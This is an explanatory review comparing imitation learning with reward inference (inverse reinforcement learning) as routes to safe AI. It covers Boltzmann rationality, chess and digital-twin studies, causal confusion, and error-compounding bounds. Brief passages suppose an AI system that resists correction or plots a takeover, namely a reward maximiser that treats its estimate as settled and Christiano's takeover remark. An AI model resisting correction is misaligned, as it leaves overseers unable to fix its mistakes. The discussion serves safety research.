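# Imitating a particular person or inferring that person's goals: how the two approaches compare on safety

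## Two ways to learn from a person

An AI system can learn from a person's behaviour in two ways. It can imitate the person, doing what they do in each situation, or it can infer the goals that would explain their behaviour and pursue those goals by its own means. Engineers have used one or the other to steer vans, fly simulated aircraft and recommend routes to drivers. The choice matters for AI safety because nobody can write out in code everything a person wants from a machine. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an older example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear what score the robot should try to raise. A person's behaviour is evidence about what that score should be, and the two methods use this evidence differently.

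*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes learning "how" an expert solves a task from learning "why" the expert behaves that way. The survey calls both "imitation learning", as does much of the technical literature. A narrower sense of the term is more useful for comparing safety. In this sense, an imitator is a system that chooses actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour it learns from, and does nothing beyond that.

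### States, actions, policies and rewards

Both methods use the terms of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choice over time. A state is the situation at one moment, including everything that matters for what happens next. For a self-driving van, it might include the camera image and the speed. An action is something the decision maker can do in that state. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$.

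A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is a rule giving the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. It describes only behavior. If a driver turns left at a certain junction 80% of the time, the policy includes that probability but not the driver's reason for turning.

A reward function, $r(s,a)$, is a numerical score for actions or outcomes that stands for what someone wants. Rewards arrive one step at a time, but sensible choices look ahead, so the theory also defines the value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, as the immediate reward plus the worth of everything that follows:

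$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. Chess shows why reward and value need separate names. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so almost every move brings no immediate reward, yet some moves are far more valuable than others.

### Copying the policy, or inferring the reward

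To build an imitator, engineers record the demonstrator's states and actions and train a model to predict the action from the state. When the system runs, it observes the current state, draws an action from the predicted probabilities, carries it out, and repeats this in the next state. Training is ordinary supervised learning and doesn't assume that the demonstrator acts well or for any purpose. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that the imitator is not generally meant to outperform the expert.

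Reward inference, whose main form is inverse reinforcement learning, starts from the same recordings, but the designer must also choose a rationality model, which is an assumed link between a person's reward function and what the person does, including mistakes. Because people make mistakes, their wants alone do not predict their behaviour. The computer then searches over candidate reward functions. For each candidate, it uses the rationality model to predict how a person with those wants would behave, compares the prediction with the recordings, and moves towards candidates that make the recordings more probable. Some versions settle on a single best candidate, while others, such as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, keep many candidates and assign each a probability.

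The system then looks for the policy that earns the most inferred reward, which may include actions the demonstrator never took. This is most of the method's appeal, since a reward function can guide a car on roads that no demonstrator drove. It also means that the system optimises for any error in the inferred reward. Chatbot developers combine the two methods, but each is easier to reason about on its own.

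The most common rationality model is Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, beta:

$$P(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Beta measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At $\beta = 0$, the person chooses at random, whatever the actions' values. As beta grows without limit, the probability that the person takes the best action approaches 1. For a given beta between these extremes, the odds between two actions depend only on the gap in their values. If one action is better by 1 unit, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks it over the other about 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 2$ about 88% of the time.

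This formula rests on two psychological assumptions. The first is that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, which seems broadly right. The second is that people have no systematic bias toward worse actions. For any positive beta, the action a person takes most often must therefore be the one they value most, so the model cannot represent someone who regularly does what they would rather not do.

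### Ana and the doughnuts

Ana means to eat salad for lunch, but she passes a doughnut shop on the way, and on 7 days in 10 she buys a doughnut instead. Passing the shop is a recurring state with two possible actions, buying a doughnut or going on to get salad. A machine that observes her purchases will start ordering lunch for her.

An imitator reproduces the frequencies of Ana's choices, so it buys doughnuts on 70% of days and salads on 30%. To do this, it has to choose at random with those probabilities. A system that always took Ana's most probable action would buy doughnuts every day, and would not be an imitator in the strict sense.

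Reward inference with Boltzmann rationality goes through the odds. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for the other cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{doughnut})}{P(\text{salad})} = \beta\,\big[Q(\text{doughnut}) - Q(\text{salad})\big]$$

The left side is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, so with $\beta = 1$ the doughnut's reward is 0.85 units higher than the salad's. A system that maximises this reward buys doughnuts every day.

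With $\beta = 2$ the model assumes Ana chooses more carefully, so a smaller difference in value is enough to produce the same 70%. The gap halves to 0.42, but the maximiser still buys a doughnut every day, as it would with any positive $\beta$. The value of $\beta$ starts to matter when a designer adds a term measured on another scale, such as a health penalty of 0.6 units for each doughnut. With that penalty, the doughnut is still worth 0.25 more than the salad at $\beta = 1$, but it is worth 0.18 less at $\beta = 2$, so Ana gets salad every day even though the recordings and the penalty are the same.

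(The 7 in 10 has to be a long-run rate for any of this to carry weight. Over just ten lunches, a person tossing a fair coin would end up with seven or more doughnuts about 17% of the time.)

The doughnut diet comes from maximising the inferred reward. If the system instead drew its actions from the fitted Boltzmann model, it would buy doughnuts 70% of the time, just as the imitator does. A system that maximises the reward would buy them every time, even though their estimated reward is only modestly higher.

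The purchase records don't show that Ana intends to eat salad. If that intention is a better guide to what she wants than her purchases are, and the shop window is only a temptation, the imitator buys her the wrong lunch on 7 days in 10 and the maximiser does so every day. If she does prefer doughnuts, the imitator is wrong on 3 days in 10 and the maximiser is never wrong.

### Where the methods came from

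The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded states and actions. An early and influential example was ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its first version learned from 1,200 synthetic pictures of roads. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a later version that learned from about five minutes of human driving and then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

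Pomerleau also saw a problem with learning from a competent driver, who stays in the middle of the road and so gives the network no examples of getting back from the edge. He made 14 extra copies of each camera image, shifted sideways by various amounts, and adjusted the steering direction for each one. This worked, but the extra examples came from the programmer's geometry rather than the driver's behavior.

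The following year, in *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) built an autopilot from logs of people flying a flight simulator. An induction program turned the logs into a decision tree, which then flew the simulated plane along a set flight plan. Programs that copied people this way were often brittle, and it was hard to see from the tree what the pilot had been trying to do. Some of their builders therefore looked for ways to represent an operator's goals separately from the operator's skill.

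Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) presented the first algorithms for it. One motive was to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is pursuing. Another was that a reward function is often a much shorter description of a skill than the policy is, so it might be easier to learn. Even assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal, Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal.

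This ambiguity does no harm for some purposes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. The algorithm uses an inferred reward to imitate the expert well. Its guarantee does not extend to a system that maximizes the inferred reward in a new environment.

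Real demonstrators are not optimal, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) addresses this. Many patterns of behaviour can match the averages in a set of demonstrations. The method picks the pattern with the greatest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond what the data require. This gives a Boltzmann-like rule over whole routes. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

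Applying the exponential to whole routes gives different probabilities from applying it to single turns. For example, three equally good routes might lead from A to B, with two of them sharing their first stretch. The rule over whole routes gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann rule applied turn by turn, with each turn scored by the best route beyond it, gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. "Boltzmann rationality" therefore refers to a small family of models that can give different predictions about the same person.

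Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whom they tracked by GPS for 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. The road map had more than 300,000 segments, and the reward depended on features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's predicted route covered 79% of the distance the driver took, and for 53% of trips the match was at least 90%. A baseline that assumes drivers take the fastest route scored 72% and 43% on the same measures. The learned reward improved the predictions, but most of the accuracy could be achieved by guessing that taxi drivers want the fastest route.

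### The same model in econometrics

Economists had developed nearly the same method earlier. Harold Zurcher managed a bus fleet in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to replace each bus's engine. In 1987 the economist John Rust worked backwards from those decisions to the costs Zurcher was most likely weighing. The course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1*, which explain the calculation, treat "dynamic discrete choice", the economists' name for such models, and "inverse reinforcement learning" as two names for the same thing.

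Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under matching assumptions, and given the same reward function, the economists' standard model and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning predict exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish them. They differ in how they explain why a person does not always choose the same thing. In the economists' version, Ana has reasons that vary from day to day and that the observer cannot see, such as a craving or a heavy breakfast, and she makes the right choice each time. In the maximum-entropy version, she places some value on randomness itself. Rawat and Rust are sceptical of that as psychology, since it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They also describe a third explanation, from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in which the variation is error.

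For prediction the choice among these stories is idle. For a machine that acts on Ana's behalf it is not. Set the salad's reward at 0 and the doughnut's at 0.85, keep $\beta = 1$, and work out the average daily value of each arrangement:

| Why Ana sometimes buys salad | Ana chooses | Imitator chooses | Maximiser chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She slips | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| She has reasons the observer cannot see | 1.20 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
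| She values variety for its own sake | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.85 |

If the salads are slips, the maximiser improves on Ana by removing them. If she has hidden reasons, both machines do worse than she does because neither can tell a salad day from a doughnut day, and the imitator does worst because it buys salads on the wrong days. If she likes variety, the imitator does as well as Ana, while the maximiser gets her preferences wrong. These comparisons all assume that the doughnut is the better choice on average, which her intentions call into doubt.

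Economists distinguish "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour, from "structural" models, which try to recover the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust compare the first to imitation and the second to reward inference. The usual argument for structural models is that they can predict how people would respond to conditions nobody has seen. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years, so the historical record contains little evidence of what Danes would do under a low tax. A group of economists that included Rust estimated car owners' preferences and used the estimates to simulate the effects of a range of other tax rates.

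That argument depends on recovering the right preferences. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that both fields get a unique answer only by making strong assumptions in advance, many of them hard to check. They also acknowledge that a wrongly identified reward can fail in a new environment in the same way a cloned policy does. Their example is a car that gets its reward function from city driving and then has to drive on country roads.

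Scale is less of an obstacle to reward inference than it was. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Knowledge of human error has advanced less. Rawat and Rust point out that people are not perfect optimisers, since programs can beat every human at chess and Go. The safety case for reward inference therefore depends on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly, and on telling a failure to optimise apart from a mistaken belief, but they find relatively little work on either problem.

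### What "safe" means here

People who call one of these methods safer than the other may mean different things. One meaning is that the system never does anything disastrous and irreversible. Another is that it serves the person's real interests, which is close to how Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) framed the problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that for a machine to help people and pose no unwarranted risks, its values need to align with theirs, and they modelled a robot that tries to maximize a human's reward function without knowing at first what that function is. A third meaning is that people can still stop, retrain or overrule the system after they discover a mistake.

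The two approaches may well rank differently on avoiding disasters, routine performance and accepting correction. A faithful copy of a cautious but mediocre doctor would be unlikely to cause a disaster, but would keep missing the diagnoses the doctor misses. A system maximising a nearly correct reward might serve most patients better than the doctor does, yet still do something terrible in the rare case where the error in the reward matters. The copy would probably accept correction about as well as the doctor would, and some doctors take it badly. The maximiser's response to correction depends a good deal on whether it treats its estimate of the reward as settled.

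## How closely a machine can copy one particular person

A faithful copy of a cautious doctor would share the doctor's caution, but this only helps if engineers can build one. Suppose a bank wants to automate lending by copying Omar, a loan officer who is unusually hard to pressure. The system might decide as loan officers in general do, as Omar does on the kinds of application he sees every week, or as Omar would in a situation he has never faced, such as a director telling him to approve a loan to the director's brother and delete the file.

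These are three different targets. Write $\pi_i(a|s)$ for the policy of person $i$. The average policy of a population of $N$ people is

$$\bar\pi(a|s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a|s)$$

A population imitator matches the average policy $\bar\pi$, while an individual imitator matches one person's policy $\pi_i$, either only in situations like the recorded ones or in new situations as well. The average policy may not describe anyone. If half the bank's officers always approve a certain kind of loan and the other half always refuse it, the average policy approves it with probability one half, which no officer does.

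New situations matter most for safety. An imitator is appealing because it won't do what the person wouldn't do, and that has to hold in situations nobody recorded. On ordinary applications, the bank can compare the machine's decisions with Omar's and fix the differences. When the director calls, the bank has no decision of Omar's to compare with, and one wrong answer could be very expensive. The bank can't use the average loan officer's decision instead, because it chose Omar for how he differs from the average.

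Researchers also test new situations least. They usually hold back a random part of the recordings and check how well the model predicts it, so the test situations resemble the training ones. To test an unusual situation, they have to stage it and watch what the person does. Even in familiar settings, researchers rarely check how closely a model matches each individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people. Of the 52 that used such predictions, 35 checked only whether the average answer was right, 11 also checked the spread of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each person's own answers to several questions.

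### Scoring a copy of an inconsistent person

Scoring an imitator by how often it agrees with the person can favour a machine that isn't an imitator. Suppose Ana buys a doughnut on 70% of days. A perfect imitator draws its choice with Ana's probabilities, so it matches her on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of days, while a machine that orders a doughnut every day matches her on 70%. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) makes the same criticism of chess research. In its tests on 16 world champions, adding a search procedure to the model lowered the share of moves it predicted correctly but brought its overall distribution of moves closer to the champion's.

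Ana's choices on two separate days would also agree with each other 58% of the time. A person's own consistency is therefore a sensible benchmark for an imitator, and researchers estimate it by asking people the same questions twice. The other benchmark is a prediction that ignores the individual. If nearly everyone in town buys doughnuts, "doughnut" is a good guess about Ana even without any information about her.

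### Chess players

Chess provides an enormous record of individual decisions. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of neural networks that each predict the move a typical player in one band of skill will make, rather than the best move. Maia therefore imitates populations of players rather than a particular person.

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, retrained Maia separately on each of 400 online players with at least 20,000 games. They tested the models on games left out of training and skipped the first ten moves, counting both sides' moves, because openings repeat so often. On average, the individual models' prediction accuracy was 4 to 5 percentage points higher than that of the best-matching Maia. For players with 40,000 games, individual training raised the share of moves predicted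 correctly from 52.8% to 58.0%. With only 1,000 games per player, it lowered that share from 52.7% to 49.7%.

The gain persisted deep into games, when almost no positions had appeared in the training games (only 0.02% by the thirtieth move). This is evidence that the model can generalise to new situations, though only mildly new ones, since the rules, the aim and the stakes stayed the same.

Given 100 games by an unknown player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify the player from among the 400 98% of the time, by finding which player's model predicted the most moves. Using only the player's blunders, they were right slightly more often, 98.9% of the time. People's mistakes are evidently personal and partly predictable, which is a problem for any rationality model that treats them as random slips. Recognising a player is much easier than copying one. The right model's small advantage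 on each move adds up over thousands of moves, so it can identify someone almost perfectly while still mispredicting two moves in five.

Models of individual players now need much less data. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on a varied set of players with long histories, then started each new player's model from that of the most similar player in the set. With 20 games per player, accuracy rose from a baseline of 51.4% to 53.2%. Population models have improved too. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3, whose reported accuracy is 57.1%, as the most accurate predictor of human moves. Scores from different sets of games aren't comparable, but a personal model that beat the 2020 Maia might not beat Maia-3.

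In a harder test, Hanna (2026, *Amadeus*) modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against players outside the group. He then had the models play each other and compared the results with the eight players' 1,609 real games against each other. He used a model of elite play in general as the baseline and measured differences by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

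One way of personalising the models cut the distance for choice of opening from 0.555 to 0.437 but left the distance for wins, draws and losses unchanged at 0.163. Another cut the distance for wins, draws and losses from 0.164 to 0.150 but barely helped with openings. Some of the improvement in openings is an artefact of small samples. Because some pairs had as few as 25 real games, Hanna's simulations gave an expected distance of 0.38 for the generic model and 0.32 for the personal ones even if each were exactly right. Still, the identities did matter, since of all 40,320 ways to assign the eight models to the eight players, the correct one matched the real openings best.

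### Digital twins

Other researchers build "digital twins" by giving a language model a long description of someone and having it answer questions as that person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People", used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict answers that the researchers withheld from the description.

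Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, abilities and economic preferences, and later repeated 88 of them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave new questions to 1,784 of these people and their digital twins, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues re-examined both sets of twins, along with two other datasets, and added a baseline that the original studies lacked, which predicts each person's answer to a question as the average of everyone else's.

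| Test | Baseline | Twin with individual data | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: social attitudes, % of answers matched | 59.3 (most common answer), 60.4 (demographics) | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| Park and colleagues: economic games, average error (lower is better) | 0.28 (average choice), 0.27 (demographics) | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Peng and colleagues: new studies, closeness out of 100 | 73.4 (no description), 74.6 (demographics) | 74.8 | none |
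| Ahn and colleagues: the repeated questions from *Twin-2K-500*, closeness out of 100 | 75.6 (average answer) | 72.7 | 81.6 |

On social attitudes, individual data closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and the participants' own consistency. The same data didn't help at all in the games, where people chose what to do with real money. That is discouraging for imitation, which is more about what people do than what they say about themselves.

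In the new studies, the twins scored 0.2 points higher than demographics alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Random answers would have scored 62.9. The twins were somewhat better at ranking people, with answers that correlated with the real ones at 0.20 across participants, against 0.15 for demographics alone. On the repeated questions, twins built from hundreds of a person's answers did worse than the average of other people's answers, and Ahn and colleagues found the same in all four datasets.

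The most likely reason for the mixed results is that individual data help when the new question resembles something already in the person's data. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the scored attitude questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Newer models may also help, although Peng and colleagues got no better results overall when they tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

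Ahn and colleagues took each person's difference from the average answer and used repeated questions to separate its stable part from noise. About 61% of the variance in these differences was stable. Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people. The other 55 were specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it, but such an answer exists only for questions the person has already been asked.

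More training did not solve this. Ahn and colleagues examined a model trained on people's answers in 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variation between individuals in those experiments. In 40 new experiments it explained 0.7%, less than a model without that training. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires. Most models' predictions for individuals stayed close to their predictions for people in general, and GPT-4 was only a partial exception.

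The twins' errors are also systematic. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were too well informed and too rational. The twins showed people's usual bias towards a default option in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one, which suggests that they were repeating the published result rather than predicting the person. A twin of Omar with these faults would resemble a sensible, well-read loan officer, and might be no harder to pressure than Omar's colleagues.

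### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments and named the result Centaur. They kept 10% of the participants out of training and measured the probability that Centaur gave to each choice those people made. The typical probability was about 64%, compared with 56% for the same language model without this training and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. Centaur also did well on tasks that were not in the training data, including a logical reasoning test.

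This is strong evidence that a machine can predict people in new situations, but not that it can copy a particular person. The only information Centaur uses about a participant is their earlier choices in the same experiment. When it runs by itself, it produces the range of behaviour found in the population, but individual runs are not matched to particular people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which uses a dataset three and a half times as large, reports that describing a participant to the model did not improve predictions of that person's choices. The training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant also consistently made its predictions less like human behaviour, so a commercial chatbot may be a poor starting point for an imitator.

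Centaur's critics object mostly to calling it a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism that would produce the behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives an example from an experiment in which some people plan two steps ahead and others repeat whatever choice was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces the mix of planners and repeaters but has no explicit mechanism for planning the first step. An imitator doesn't need one to match people on familiar tasks, but when the task changes, a real planner will work out a new plan, and a system that reproduces planners' choices in some other way may not. Centaur's success on new tasks is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this worry, but those tasks were psychology experiments with low stakes.

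### Right for the wrong reason

An imitator can match almost every recorded choice and still have learned the wrong rule. For example, a computer might record the camera image, the car's speed and the driver's action ten times a second while a driver waits at a red light. A 30-second wait gives 300 examples with the car at rest, and the rule "if the speed is zero, don't move" matches what the driver does in 299 of them. That rule is much easier to learn than the meaning of a small red patch in the image. An imitator that follows it will stop at its first red light and stay there after the light turns green.

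*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identifies a fundamental problem for imitation, in which the imitator learns a cue that accompanies the person's action instead of the reason for the action. In a common form of this problem, described in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), the imitator repeats its own previous action. Small errors can also build up over time, but when this kind of imitator drives a car, a single error is enough to leave the car stuck.

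The ordinary test does not catch the mistake, because the held-back recordings contain the same coincidence, and adding more recordings of the same kind would not help. If every suspicious application that Omar refused also had missing paperwork, a machine that looks only at the paperwork would agree with him on every old file. It would still approve the loan to the director's brother if the forms were complete.

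According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the 2019 paper's remedy is to train policies under many different assumptions about which inputs drive the expert's actions, then run targeted trials to find out which assumption is right. The 2019 tests used simplified, artificial settings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls the problem an ongoing hazard. Engineers have had to either find a separate fix for each case or keep asking the expert what to do while the machine runs, which is expensive.

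Reward inference can make the same mistake about goals, so none of this favours it. *Causal Machine Learning* describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a system learned a reward from people's comparisons of different behaviours. The learned reward depended on the wrong features even with large numbers of comparisons.

### When the copy can't keep up

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raises a different objection in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He grants that a machine that never does anything its user wouldn't do will not plot to take over the world unless the user would, and that this is a simple and robust reason to trust it. But machines and people have different abilities, and a machine that is superhuman in many ways may still be unable to match a person in others. The guarantee doesn't cover what such a machine will do when it tries to copy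 the person and can't.

In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, but knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can knock the pile over exactly as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks. If the robot aims to match the person's behavior as often as possible, its best policy is to knock the pile over every time, because that matches the person 5% of the time and stacking slowly never does.

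A more sophisticated measure of likeness can give the same answer. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For the robot's distribution $R$ and the human's distribution $H$ over outcomes $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,H) = \sum_x R(x)\ln\frac{R(x)}{H(x)}$$

A robot that always fails scores $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0. A robot with any chance of stacking slowly scores infinity, because the human probability of that outcome is zero. Lower scores are better, so by this measure the robot should always fail. KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping $R$ and $H$ gives the version that ordinary supervised training minimises. That version is infinite whatever this robot does, because the robot can never stack the blocks in three seconds, so it cannot be used to rank the robot's options.

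Each failure is something the person sometimes does, but the person would never fail every time. The person also never stacks the blocks slowly, which is what the user wants. A strict guarantee that a machine will do only what the person would do is therefore undesirable when the machine has different abilities. Christiano concludes that the outcome depends on how the system approximates behaviour it cannot copy exactly.

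How much this matters depends on where the machine falls short. An imitator that writes slightly clumsier emails than its user is harmless. One that reproduces the user's confident decisions but not the checking behind them could be dangerous, even though every decision looks like one the user might have made. Christiano's fallback is maximisation. The system could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or it could choose the actions that a human judge would score as the best attempt at the intended behaviour. The designer then has to worry again about errors in whatever the system maximises, a problem that imitation was supposed to avoid.

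## From small copying errors to dangerous events

Christiano's robot failed because it lacked an ability. Even an imitator that can do everything the person can will make small errors in copying them, and some of those errors can be dangerous even when the average error is small. Suppose Omar's imitator agrees with him on 99.9% of loan applications. If one application in a thousand is an attempted fraud, the imitator could be wrong about every fraud and still agree with him 99.9% of the time.

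Actions also affect which situations come up later. When Omar refuses a suspicious customer, the customer goes away. If the imitator approves a small first loan, the same customer may return with a good repayment record and ask for a much larger loan. Omar's files contain no such case, because he would have refused the first loan. So even if the imitator matches Omar's actions on average in the situations he meets, events may turn out differently than they would have under Omar.

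### How errors build up

Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator gets into. The task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the imitator's total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ can exceed the demonstrator's cost $J(\pi^*)$ by an amount that grows with the square of the task's length:

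$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, and it can spoil up to $T$ steps by taking the imitator into situations where it has no examples to follow. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100 spoiled steps, which is useless because there are only 100 steps. But a small error rate can still spoil many steps. If a car has a 1% chance of a mistake per step, leaves the road at its first mistake and never gets back, it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off the road on average.

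Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a better bound for a different kind of training. The extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is measured in the situations the imitator itself gets into, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If mistakes are easy to recover from, so that $u = 1$, the same numbers give an extra cost of at most 1 instead of 100.

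Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to reduce the imitator's error in the situations its own actions lead to. The demonstrator first does the task, and the computer trains an imitator on the recordings. The imitator then does the task, and the demonstrator labels each situation the imitator reached with the action they would have taken. The computer adds these labeled situations to the earlier data and trains a new imitator on all of it, and the process repeats.

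They tried this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Ordinary copying did not improve as they collected more laps from the human player, because the laps were all similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles because its demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free. Pomerleau had the same problem with his van and solved it with artificially shifted images, whereas DAgger gets the missing examples from the demonstrator.

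This is less reassuring for dangerous mistakes, which are often impossible to recover from. For those, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back to $T^2\epsilon$. DAgger also gets its examples by letting an imperfect imitator act, so it can make these mistakes during training. That did no lasting harm in the game, which put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, but a bank could lose money it can't recover.

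### When a longer task does no extra harm

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ordinary copying can do much better than suggested by the quadratic bound, which theorists had for years taken as a reason to prefer interactive training. They trained the imitator with the logarithmic loss, whose penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the demonstrator's action. Over a run, these penalties sum to the negative logarithm of the probability of all the demonstrator's choices in that run, so the training fits whole runs rather than separate steps.

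For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the key to the proof is the first disagreement. Until then, the imitator and the demonstrator are in the same situations. The chance that a run contains any disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and counting runs instead of steps removes the compounding. If $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner considers, and $R$ the largest total reward a run can earn, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

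$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ now stands for expected reward rather than cost. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 runs and $\delta = 0.01$, the imitator loses at most about 1.5% of $R$, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. (If every step can earn a full unit of reward, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, which still beats $T^2$.) In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not make the imitator worse.

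The result holds only if the same model chooses at every step and the demonstrator is consistent. A separate model for each step would make $|\Pi|$ grow with $T$. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, as Ana does at lunchtime, the error can shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many runs. In the worst case, if every step earns its own reward, the number of runs needed again grows with $T^2$.

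Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, interactive training can't improve on this. They measured the data it needs in whole runs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts each situation the demonstrator labels, and proves that interactive training can need fewer labels where mistakes are easy to recover from.

A more serious condition is realizability, the assumption that the true demonstrator is among the models the learner considers. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the penalty for long tasks returns without this assumption. Even with unlimited data, a method that adds up a loss over steps can have an error about $T$ times that of the best model available to it. The recordings contain enough information to keep this factor constant, but the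 known method for doing so takes too much computation to be practical.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give a simple example. A model uses a single adjustable number in both a common context and a rare one that comes up once in $T$ runs. No value of the number suits both. The best choice fits only the common context, for an overall error of about $1/T$. But the logarithmic loss adds up over all $T$ steps of the rare run and becomes so large that training fits the rare context instead, and the model does badly in the common one. For one class of simple models, they found a fast algorithm that reduces the error amplification factor from $T$ to about $\sqrt{T}$. They also proved that, under a standard conjecture about computation, no fast algorithm that must return a model of this kind can do better in general.

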